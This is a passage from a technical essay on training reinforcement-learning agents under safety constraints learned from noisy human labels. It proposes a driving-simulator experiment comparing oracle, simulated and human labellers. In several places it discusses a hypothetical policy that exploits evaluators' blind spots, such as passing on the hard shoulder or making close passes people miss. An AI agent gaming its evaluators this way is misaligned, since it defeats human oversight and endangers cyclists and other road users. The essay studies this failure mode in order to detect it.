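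Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and they reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The reversed decisions were on more divisive comments. Because real people supplied the labels and chose the jurors, this is better evidence about human disagreement than any test with injected errors. But the study covered only comments and did not train an agent on the juries' verdicts.

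For a learned constraint, the jury could label segments in place of the evaluators, and the engineer could vary its membership with the situation. Gordon and colleagues suggest adding women to the jury when a comment concerns women, and a driving agent's jury could likewise include cyclists whenever a cyclist is in view. This would help in cases where Dawid–Skene fails because different people understand different hazards. The engineer would still have to decide how many jurors must object before a manoeuvre gets a cost, because a simple majority could still overrule the cyclists.

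The method needs personal information about the evaluators and enough labels from each. In this data set, everyone rated at least 20 comments, for a total of about 538,000 ratings. The method predicts what people would say, including their mistakes, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly when systematic errors affect most jurors. It also doesn't determine who should be on the jury, and somebody could use it to exclude the people whom the agent endangers.

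### Caution in the constraint itself

Engineers can also leave a margin for errors in the learned cost, most simply by lowering the threshold. If evaluators miss 30% of unsafe steps at random and raise no false alarms, a limit of 28 on a soft cost keeps the true cost at or below 40. In Low and colleagues' Hopper tests with correct labels, the true cost more than doubled when they loosened the requirement, which suggests that such a setting does affect the true cost.

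Lowering the threshold can't restrain behaviour that has a learned cost of zero. The hypothetical agent that passes on the hard shoulder would satisfy even a threshold of zero. A lower threshold would make every other manoeuvre harder, which might push the agent towards passing on the hard shoulder, the manoeuvre that the evaluators overlooked.

A more selective approach adds caution where labels are scarce. The agent replaces its best estimate of each step's cost with an upper confidence bound, the highest value still reasonably compatible with the labels. If a kind of step has received $n$ independent "safe" labels and no "unsafe" ones, the 95% upper bound on its chance of an "unsafe" label is $1-0.05^{1/n}$.

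| "Safe" labels, with no "unsafe" ones | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |

If RLSF applied its cutoff of one half to this bound, a step would need at least five "safe" labels before RLSF stopped assigning it a cost. An evaluator who misses a hazard 30% of the time has a 0.2% chance of labeling it "safe" five times in a row. The bound doesn't help with a hazard that evaluators miss 60% of the time, because with enough labels the bound settles at 40%, below the cutoff.

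This remedy also makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, including harmless shortcuts that the evaluator would have approved. The engineer can prevent this by asking for extra labels on promising but uncertain manoeuvres, preferably in a simulator.

Chirra and colleagues instead raised RLSF's threshold by a constant $\delta$. This is safe only if $\delta$ is no larger than $b$, the amount by which the learned cost exceeds the true cost. Suppose the threshold is 25, $\delta$ is 8, and harmless steps add 10 to the learned cost, so $b$ is 10. A policy at the raised threshold has a learned cost of 33 and a true cost of 23, which is within the original limit.

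If evaluators also overlook hazards that add 6 to the true cost, the learned cost is still 33, but the true cost is 29 and the policy is unsafe. If the overlooked hazards added more than 10, $b$ would be negative and even the original threshold would be too loose. Reward would still rise with $\delta$, as it did on Car Circle, so an engineer who tuned $\delta$ by its effect on reward would get no warning that the threshold was too loose. Without a reliable estimate of the missed hazards, the threshold should stay where it is or go down.

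### How to spend 1,000 labels

Most of these remedies need extra labels, so an engineer who can collect only a fixed number must choose between checking old segments and labelling new ones. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 labels, assuming that 3% of segments are unsafe and that evaluators independently miss 20% of hazards and wrongly flag 1% of safe segments. Where a segment has five labels, the majority vote is used.

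| | 1,000 segments labelled once | 200 segments labelled five times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe segments in the sample | 30 | 6 |
| Unsafe segments labelled "unsafe" | 24 | 5.7 |
| Safe segments labelled "unsafe" | 9.7 | Almost none |
| Chance of including a hazard that occurs in 1 segment in 300 | 96% | 49% |

Repeated labels are much more accurate, but labeling each segment once identifies four times as many hazards. A network can average out some of the errors in single labels if similar segments appear several times. Single labels seem the better choice for training a cost function, as long as the evaluators are reasonably accurate.

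Research on image recognition partly supports this. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) proves that labelling each item once is best when worker quality is above a certain threshold. In its experiments, including one with a budget of 1.2 million labels, a method that uses the trained network to help estimate worker quality did best with one label per image. Standard EM improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because it estimates worker quality only from how well workers agree with each other. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found a smaller difference when people marked objects in images. On one medical data set, 15,000 images labelled twice and 10,000 labelled three times gave almost the same accuracy. It concludes that repeated labels don't always help but can be useful when the budget is small.

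Labeling every segment only once has a serious drawback, because it doesn't show how often evaluators disagree. An engineer could instead collect one label for each of 750 segments and five labels for each of another 50. A random 50 would contain only one or two unsafe segments, so it would be better to choose segments where the network's predictions are uncertain, although evaluators will disagree more about these than about ordinary driving.

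Rechecking "safe" labels at random finds few missed hazards for the number of labels it uses. At the error rates in the table, about one "safe" label in 160 is wrong, and a second evaluator would catch four in five of those, so finding each missed hazard would take about 200 labels. Labelling 200 new segments instead would reveal about five hazards. Rechecking is more useful for manoeuvres that the current policy repeats on almost every trip, because a single wrong label there could affect thousands of trips, and RLSF's sampling rule is unlikely to send those manoeuvres back to the evaluator.

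## What experiment would test a learned constraint with real people?

The experiment would train one algorithm several times and change only who labels its behaviour, which none of the safety studies with people did.

### A driving task

A driving simulator suits the experiment because it can calculate a true cost and nobody gets hurt. Suppose the agent has to cross a simulated town quickly, and the hazards are passing a cyclist too closely, cutting in sharply after an overtake, and leaving the road. The researchers write a true cost function for these hazards, which includes how fast each gap is closing, and don't change it once labelling begins. Training starts from a policy that can already stay in its lane, since nearly every clip of an untrained policy would be unsafe.

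Evaluators watch ten-second clips and label each one safe or unsafe, so they need to know what "unsafe" means. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance and that somebody else apply them, which makes gaps easier to notice. Three of the paper's authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success.

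For the driving clips, the instructions could ask people to answer "unsafe" if the car does anything a careful driver would not do, even for a moment and even if no accident follows. People would still decide for themselves what counts as careful, because the constraint is supposed to capture their standard of caution.

### Four sources of labels

The same algorithm learns from an oracle, from an oracle with uniform errors, from a simulation fitted to human data, and from people.

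To build the fitted simulation, the researchers first run a pilot with 30 people who take no further part. A simple model of their answers is

$$P(\text{“unsafe”})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_h+\alpha_i+\gamma_j)}}.$$

Here $b_h$ is the general tendency to object to hazard type $h$ (harmless clips count as their own type), $\alpha_i$ is the strictness of evaluator $i$, and $\gamma_j$ is how alarming clip $j$ looks. All the simulated evaluators share the same $\gamma_j$, so they tend to miss the same clips, as people do. The pilot should include some sessions in which 20% of clips contain a hazard and others in which 3% do, so that the researchers can estimate $b_h$ separately at each rate.

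The oracle with uniform errors should make as many mistakes as people do. Suppose people in the pilot miss 40% of rare hazards and wrongly flag 1% of safe clips. They would mislabel about 22 of 1,000 clips that include 30 hazards, so the oracle should flip 2.2% of its labels.

| | Hazards missed, out of 30 | Safe clips flagged, out of 970 |
|---|---|---|
| People and the fitted simulation | 12 | 10 |
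| Oracle with uniform errors | 0.7 | 21 |

The number of errors is the same but the pattern is very different. Each comparison between neighbouring sources therefore has its own meaning:

| Comparison | What changes | What a large gap would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and uniform errors | The number of wrong labels | The algorithm can't cope with even random errors at the human rate |
| Uniform errors and fitted simulation | Which labels are wrong | The pattern of human errors does damage that random flips don't show |
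| Fitted simulation and people | Everything the model of the evaluator leaves out | People drift, tire or react to new behaviour in ways the pilot didn't capture |

The second comparison changes two things at once, because human errors are mostly misses and also cluster on certain clips. A fifth arm could separate the two by using the human miss and false-alarm rates but choosing at random which clips to mislabel. It would need no extra human work.

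An "error" here is any departure from the true cost function, so some errors may be cases where people applied a different standard rather than made a mistake. Results from the first three arms can't distinguish these cases from mistakes, which is one reason the finished policies need a second score from people.

### Keeping everything else equal

The arms can use the same clips only at the start, because each policy soon drives differently and produces different clips. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on robot policies, fixes a common pool of experience before it compares methods, so that no method benefits from having collected better data. In the driving experiment, the first 400 of 1,000 labels could come from such a pool. The researchers would then save each arm's policy and collect the other 600 labels in three rounds of 200 from that arm's new driving.

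The saved policies show the effect of the labels when the clips are identical. The final policies also reflect the feedback loop, in which a policy exploits an error and an evaluator may notice. If the gap between the people and the oracle is larger for the final policies than for the saved ones, the feedback loop is making the human errors worse.

The scripts should also take as long as people do to label each round, so that slow labelling can't explain part of a gap between scripts and people, as it could in the Atari experiments.

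The researchers should run the oracle arm first. If 1,000 perfect labels don't produce a safe policy, imperfect ones are unlikely to, and the label budget has to go up before anyone pays an evaluator. They should also decide in advance which version of each policy to test, so that no one can pick whichever version happened to do best. *Mulligan* (2026), which collected data for learning on real robots, fixes the number of training steps before its simulated tests and scores the policy from that point.

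### Two scores for every policy

Each finished policy drives on roads not used in training. The simulator calculates the true cost, and evaluators who gave none of the training labels watch the drives and say whether the car did anything a careful driver would not do.

Recruits should join the labelling group or the held-out group at random. If cyclists labelled the clips and motorists judged the results, a gap might only reflect who was in each group. Even with random assignment, both groups may overlook the same hazards, so the true cost is still necessary.

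The evaluators shouldn't know which arm produced a drive. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a procedure for real robots that would also work for videos. For each starting position, the researchers ran every policy in random order before moving to the next. The operator couldn't tell which policy was running, and changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention affected all the policies about equally. *Mulligan* kept the order sealed until the session ended. For the driving videos, each evaluator would see all four arms on the same road in random order, so a strict evaluator would be equally strict with each.

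Mixing in some drives by careful human drivers also helps, because it gives a baseline for the agent. If held-out evaluators accept only 92% of the careful human drives, an agent with 90% of its drives accepted is doing well. *PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark in which the operator didn't know which model was running, included 396 human runs among about 995.

Evaluators should record what went wrong as well as whether something did. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. When one policy failed, it usually hadn't grasped the bar or had dropped it. The other always picked up the bar, but when it failed, it took the bar to the wrong place. Likewise, two driving policies with the same number of violations might endanger different people.

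### When the two scores disagree

Here are some invented results for the four arms:

| Source of labels | Violation-free drives, by true cost | Drives accepted by held-out evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 90% | 84% |
| Oracle with uniform errors | 87% | 82% |
| Fitted simulation | 68% | 80% |
| People | 65% | 89% |

The pattern of errors causes most of the damage as measured by true cost, lowering the share of violation-free drives by 19 percentage points. But the held-out evaluators judge the policy trained on people's labels to be the best of the four.

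People may have taught that policy something the cost function leaves out, such as not following a cyclist so closely that the cyclist feels threatened. Or the held-out evaluators may overlook the same close passes that the training evaluators did. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether to use the policy, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is correct.

It can help if the researchers show the disputed drives to held-out evaluators again, in slow motion and with distances and speeds on the screen.

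| | Evaluators accept the drive | Evaluators reject the drive |
|---|---|---|
| The true cost shows no violation | Both scores agree that it is safe | If the rejection stands after a second look, the cost function probably lacks something people care about |
| The true cost shows a violation | If they now reject it, they had missed the hazard; if not, they apply a looser standard | Both scores agree that it is unsafe |

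Evaluators may change their answer about a drive simply because the researchers have drawn attention to it. The second look should therefore include drives on which the two scores agreed. If evaluators also reverse many of those answers, their reversals on the disputed drives mean little.

An experiment can show how often people still accept a pass that breaks the written limit, but someone has to decide whether the limit or people's judgment should prevail in those cases.

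### Checking the evaluators

The training labels alone don't show how reliable the people were. Suppose a panel of five labels the 1,000 clips for one policy, 200 each, over five days. Each person could also label 20 of their clips a second time, at least a day after the first, and 30 extra clips whose true cost the researchers know. Each person's 50 extra answers don't go into training, so every arm still learns from 1,000 labels.

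The repeated clips measure each person's consistency, and the planted ones measure misses and false alarms. The planted clips should come from a large bank, perhaps 20 different clips for each hazard type, because a miss rate based on one clip might only show that the clip is confusing.

Planting too many hazards would make the measured miss rate too low, because people miss fewer hazards when hazards are common. If 3% of ordinary clips contain a hazard and three of the 30 planted clips do, the overall share rises only to about 4%. Each person sees each hazard type once among the planted clips, but 170 people give 170 answers per type. If they miss 40% of close passes, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, or somewhat more because several people see the same clip.

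The researchers should report the rates for each hazard type separately and track them from round to round. Suppose the training evaluators miss 20% of close passes in the common pool but 60% of those in the last round. Either they have become less attentive or the policy has learned to pass cyclists in a way that they don't notice. The researchers can use the planted clips to find out which. If the evaluators still catch the planted close passes as often as before, the higher miss rate is due to a change in the policy's behaviour.

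How many people should judge each finished drive depends on how well they agree. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings, describes a way to choose the number. A pilot estimates $\rho_1$, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}.$$

*PainterBench* aims for a reliability of 0.75, which requires three evaluators if $\rho_1$ is 0.5 and five if it is 0.39, the value in an earlier collection of creativity ratings. *PainterBench* had a pilot of only 30 drawings, so it planned for the low end of the plausible range of $\rho_1$ and collected twelve ratings per drawing. However, the formula treats disagreement as noise. If cyclists and motorists disagree about a drive, a larger panel will measure the average verdict more precisely but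 won't remove their disagreement.

### People, roads and training seeds all vary

The claim that TraCeS works with human labels covers more than one group of people, one set of roads and one training run. Each of these can change the result by chance, so the analysis has to include all three. One way is to add a term for each training seed to the model of Homan and colleagues, which already separates the effects of people and items.

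Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show how ignoring who gave which rating affects an analysis. They used the 350 DICES conversations to simulate a comparison between two models, one that answered as the human raters did and one that gave random answers 30% of the time. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout.

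The effect was larger on a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five, although the best number depended on the measure. For the majority label on those comments, one rating per comment gave the lowest p-values.

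Such an analysis requires data that record who gave each label, at least under a pseudonym. A simpler check is to repeat the comparison, leaving out one evaluator at a time. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports such a check, planned in advance. All four raters preferred the AI's consultations, by margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points, and the result held when any one rater was removed. However, four raters provide little evidence about whether a fifth would agree.

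*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. The same applies to roads, since a hundred drives past the same cyclist are good evidence about that cyclist only. In the driving experiment, each training seed should therefore get its own ten test roads, and the policies with that seed in all four arms should share them.

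Training seeds are the easiest of the three to forget, because one trained policy can produce thousands of drives. *PAVE* treats the seed as the independent unit, so three seeds with 100 trials each give it a sample size of three. Larger projects often estimate uncertainty for the particular policies they trained. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports 1,800 blind, randomised trials on real robots, but its estimates don't show how much the results would change if the team trained those policies again.

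In the human arm, every seed also needs its own panel of evaluators. Otherwise the spread between seeds won't include differences between people, as it didn't in the study by Rahtz and colleagues.

### How many runs are enough?

The human study of TraCeS, with 66.7% of 30 runs free of falls against 50.0% for RLSF, shows how little so few runs can settle. Even if all 60 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

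$$\sqrt{\frac{0.667\times0.333}{30}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}=0.125.$$

The difference is 16.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −8 to +41 points (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). The result is compatible with a large advantage for TraCeS or a modest one for RLSF.

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. The number of independent runs that each method needs for this is

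$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true success rates. For 66.7% and 50.0% it comes to about 133.

Runs that share a seed come from the same policy and tend to turn out alike, so they carry less information than independent runs. If there are $m$ runs per seed and $\rho$ is the correlation between two of them, the required number of runs grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. The results of the three TraCeS seeds suggest a correlation of about 0.1, though three seeds can't determine it with any precision. Using that value gives:

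| Runs per seed | Runs per method | Seeds per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 133 |
| 10 | 253 | 26 |
| 50 | 785 | 16 |
| 100 | 1,450 | 15 |

The experiment needs at least 14 seeds, however many runs each seed has. Three seeds can never provide more information than 30 independent runs, even with a million runs each.

The four-arm experiment makes three planned comparisons, and each one adds to the risk of a false positive. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by three, which raises the requirement from 133 independent runs to 178, or 34 seeds with ten runs each. This is still an approximation because it leaves out differences between evaluators and roads. Once the pilot has measured those differences, the researchers can simulate the whole experiment many times and count how often it detects the gap.

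Robotics papers usually have far fewer runs, most commonly 10 to 20 according to *PhAIL*. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that when a policy succeeds half the time, ten trials give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and 100 trials reduce it to 10. *PhAIL* calculates that a margin of 5 points takes about 380 runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes the TRI LBM Team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

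Testing both policies on the same roads somewhat reduces the number of roads needed. Only the roads where exactly one policy has a violation help compare them, and McNemar's test uses only those roads. Leaving shared seeds aside, detecting the difference between 66.7% and 50.0% would take about 82 roads if the policies' results differed on 30% of them, compared with 139 if their results on each road were unrelated. For a difference of 5 points, *PhAIL* estimates that 600 to 1,500 paired runs are necessary.

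Small gaps would therefore remain uncertain even in the full experiment. In the invented results, the share of violation-free drives was 3 points lower for the policy trained on people's labels than for the one trained on the fitted simulation. With 34 seeds and ten drives each, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −7 to +13 points. The simulation might overstate the share of violation-free drives by 13 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that it can replace people.

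Researchers who hope to stop an experiment early need to plan for it, because repeated checks make false positives more likely. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a study of a robot that encourages people to move, planned one early analysis and lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0294 throughout to allow for it.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare violation?

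A comparison of averages doesn't show that violations are rare. If a policy violates the constraint on a share $p$ of drives, the chance of $n$ independent drives without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record makes this chance 5%, which gives approximately

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

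| Drives without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a policy commits one violation in $n$ drives, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so it takes roughly 470 drives to show a violation rate below 1%.

A car that violates the constraint on one trip in ten, an unacceptable rate, could still complete thirty drives without a violation. A simulator can easily produce 30,000 drives and calculate their true cost, but people can't watch that many, because at half a minute each they would take 250 hours. If held-out evaluators overlook 60% of close passes, 300 drives without an objection only show that close passes occur on fewer than 2.5% of drives. It makes sense to use the true cost to bound the rate of known hazards, and to have people look for hazards that the cost function omits.

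Applied to 300 clean drives by one policy, the rule bounds that policy's violation rate, but it doesn't show that the next policy trained the same way will be safe. A claim about the training method depends on how many policies were tested. Even if all 34 policies in an arm were safe, up to 8% of policies trained that way could still be unsafe.

### Recruiting and protecting the evaluators

The groups should include drivers and people whom the car could endanger, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Their training should cover the controls and the instructions, with practice only on clear cases. If the researchers corrected every answer that differed from the true cost, they would teach people to imitate the oracle, and the human arm would no longer test how the method works with people's own judgments.

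A fixed hourly rate, which Rahtz and colleagues paid, is better than payment per clip, which rewards haste. Homan and colleagues report that their contractors' pay complied with living-wage laws in each country. Rahtz and colleagues also suggest incentives for greater care. A bonus only for spotting hazards would encourage people to object to everything, so it would also have to depend on how they judge the harmless planted clips.

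The researchers should write the rules for excluding evaluators before they see any results. They have good reason to exclude anyone who answers impossibly fast, gives every clip the same answer or repeatedly misses an obvious crash. They shouldn't exclude people for often disagreeing with the group, because that might remove the most observant evaluators. Anyone excluded should still be paid for the time they worked.

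Session length affects raters' welfare and the quality of their labels. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a large collection of ratings of AI-generated images and videos, limited people to 30 items before a compulsory half-hour break. In the driving experiment, rating 250 clips over five days would take each person about 13 minutes a day. That is comfortable, but a company whose evaluators work full shifts should expect worse labels than those from the experiment. Some panels could work in longer sessions, with breaks, to measure the difference.

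The consent form should say that participants will see simulated crashes, including crashes with cyclists, because someone who has been in a serious accident may want to decline. Participants should be able to skip a clip or stop altogether without losing pay for the time they have worked. The experiment can use animated crashes, which are probably less distressing than real footage. The form should also say that some clips will appear twice and that the researchers know the answer to others, without revealing which. An ethics board should review the plan before recruitment begins.

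A policy that drives a real vehicle could hurt someone, so Low and colleagues suggest collecting labels in simulation first. Only a finished policy that has passed the simulated tests should drive a real car, at first on a closed track with a dummy cyclist and a safety driver.

Anyone who sits in that car needs to know what it might do. *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025) offers a useful precedent. Its participants wore headsets and noise-cancelling headphones while a robot they couldn't see or hear sometimes touched them. The researchers told them in advance about the robot and the possible contact, discussed how the equipment would limit their awareness of the room, and let them withdraw without penalty.

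Physical trials are also few, and changes in the surroundings can easily affect their results. The TRI LBM Team ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition on real robots, compared with 200 in simulation. Fifty drives without a violation would show only that the violation rate is probably below about 6%. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then failed all eight attempts after the laboratory was reorganised, although the shirt started in the same positions. A track test should therefore repeat some earlier drives each day to check that conditions haven't changed.

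### What it would cost, and a cheaper version

The full experiment needs 34 panels of five people for the training labels. The table assumes 15 seconds per clip, 40 seconds per finished drive and three held-out evaluators per drive. It includes one human drive for every ten roads.

| Group | People | Judgments per person | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 250 clips | 31 |
| Training labels | 170 | 250 clips | 177 |
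| Held-out evaluators | 40 | About 105 drives | 46 |

The experiment would take about 255 hours of human work, or roughly $5,100 at $20 an hour, plus recruitment and computing costs. Each additional held-out evaluator per drive would add about 15 hours.

A much smaller version could use only the common pool of clips and three sources of labels: an oracle, an oracle with uniform errors, and people. Ten people each label 100 clips, plus 20 repeated and 30 planted ones. The researchers train 34 policies on each of the three sets of labels and calculate the policies' true cost on as many drives as they like. Ten other people then judge one drive per policy, again with three verdicts on each drive. This takes about ten hours of human time, or $200.

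This version would directly compare human and scripted labels on the same clips, which the TraCeS study did not do. It would also show roughly how often people miss each kind of hazard. But all 34 policies in the human arm would depend on the same ten people, so another ten might produce a different result. With one judged drive per policy, the difference in held-out score between two arms would have a margin of error of up to 24 points.

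Without a fitted simulation, the researchers couldn't tell whether a gap between the results from uniform errors and those from people came from the pattern of mistakes or from something missing from their model of the evaluator. The experiment also couldn't show whether people would notice and correct a dangerous shortcut once a policy had started to use it, because nobody would label the trained policies' behavior.
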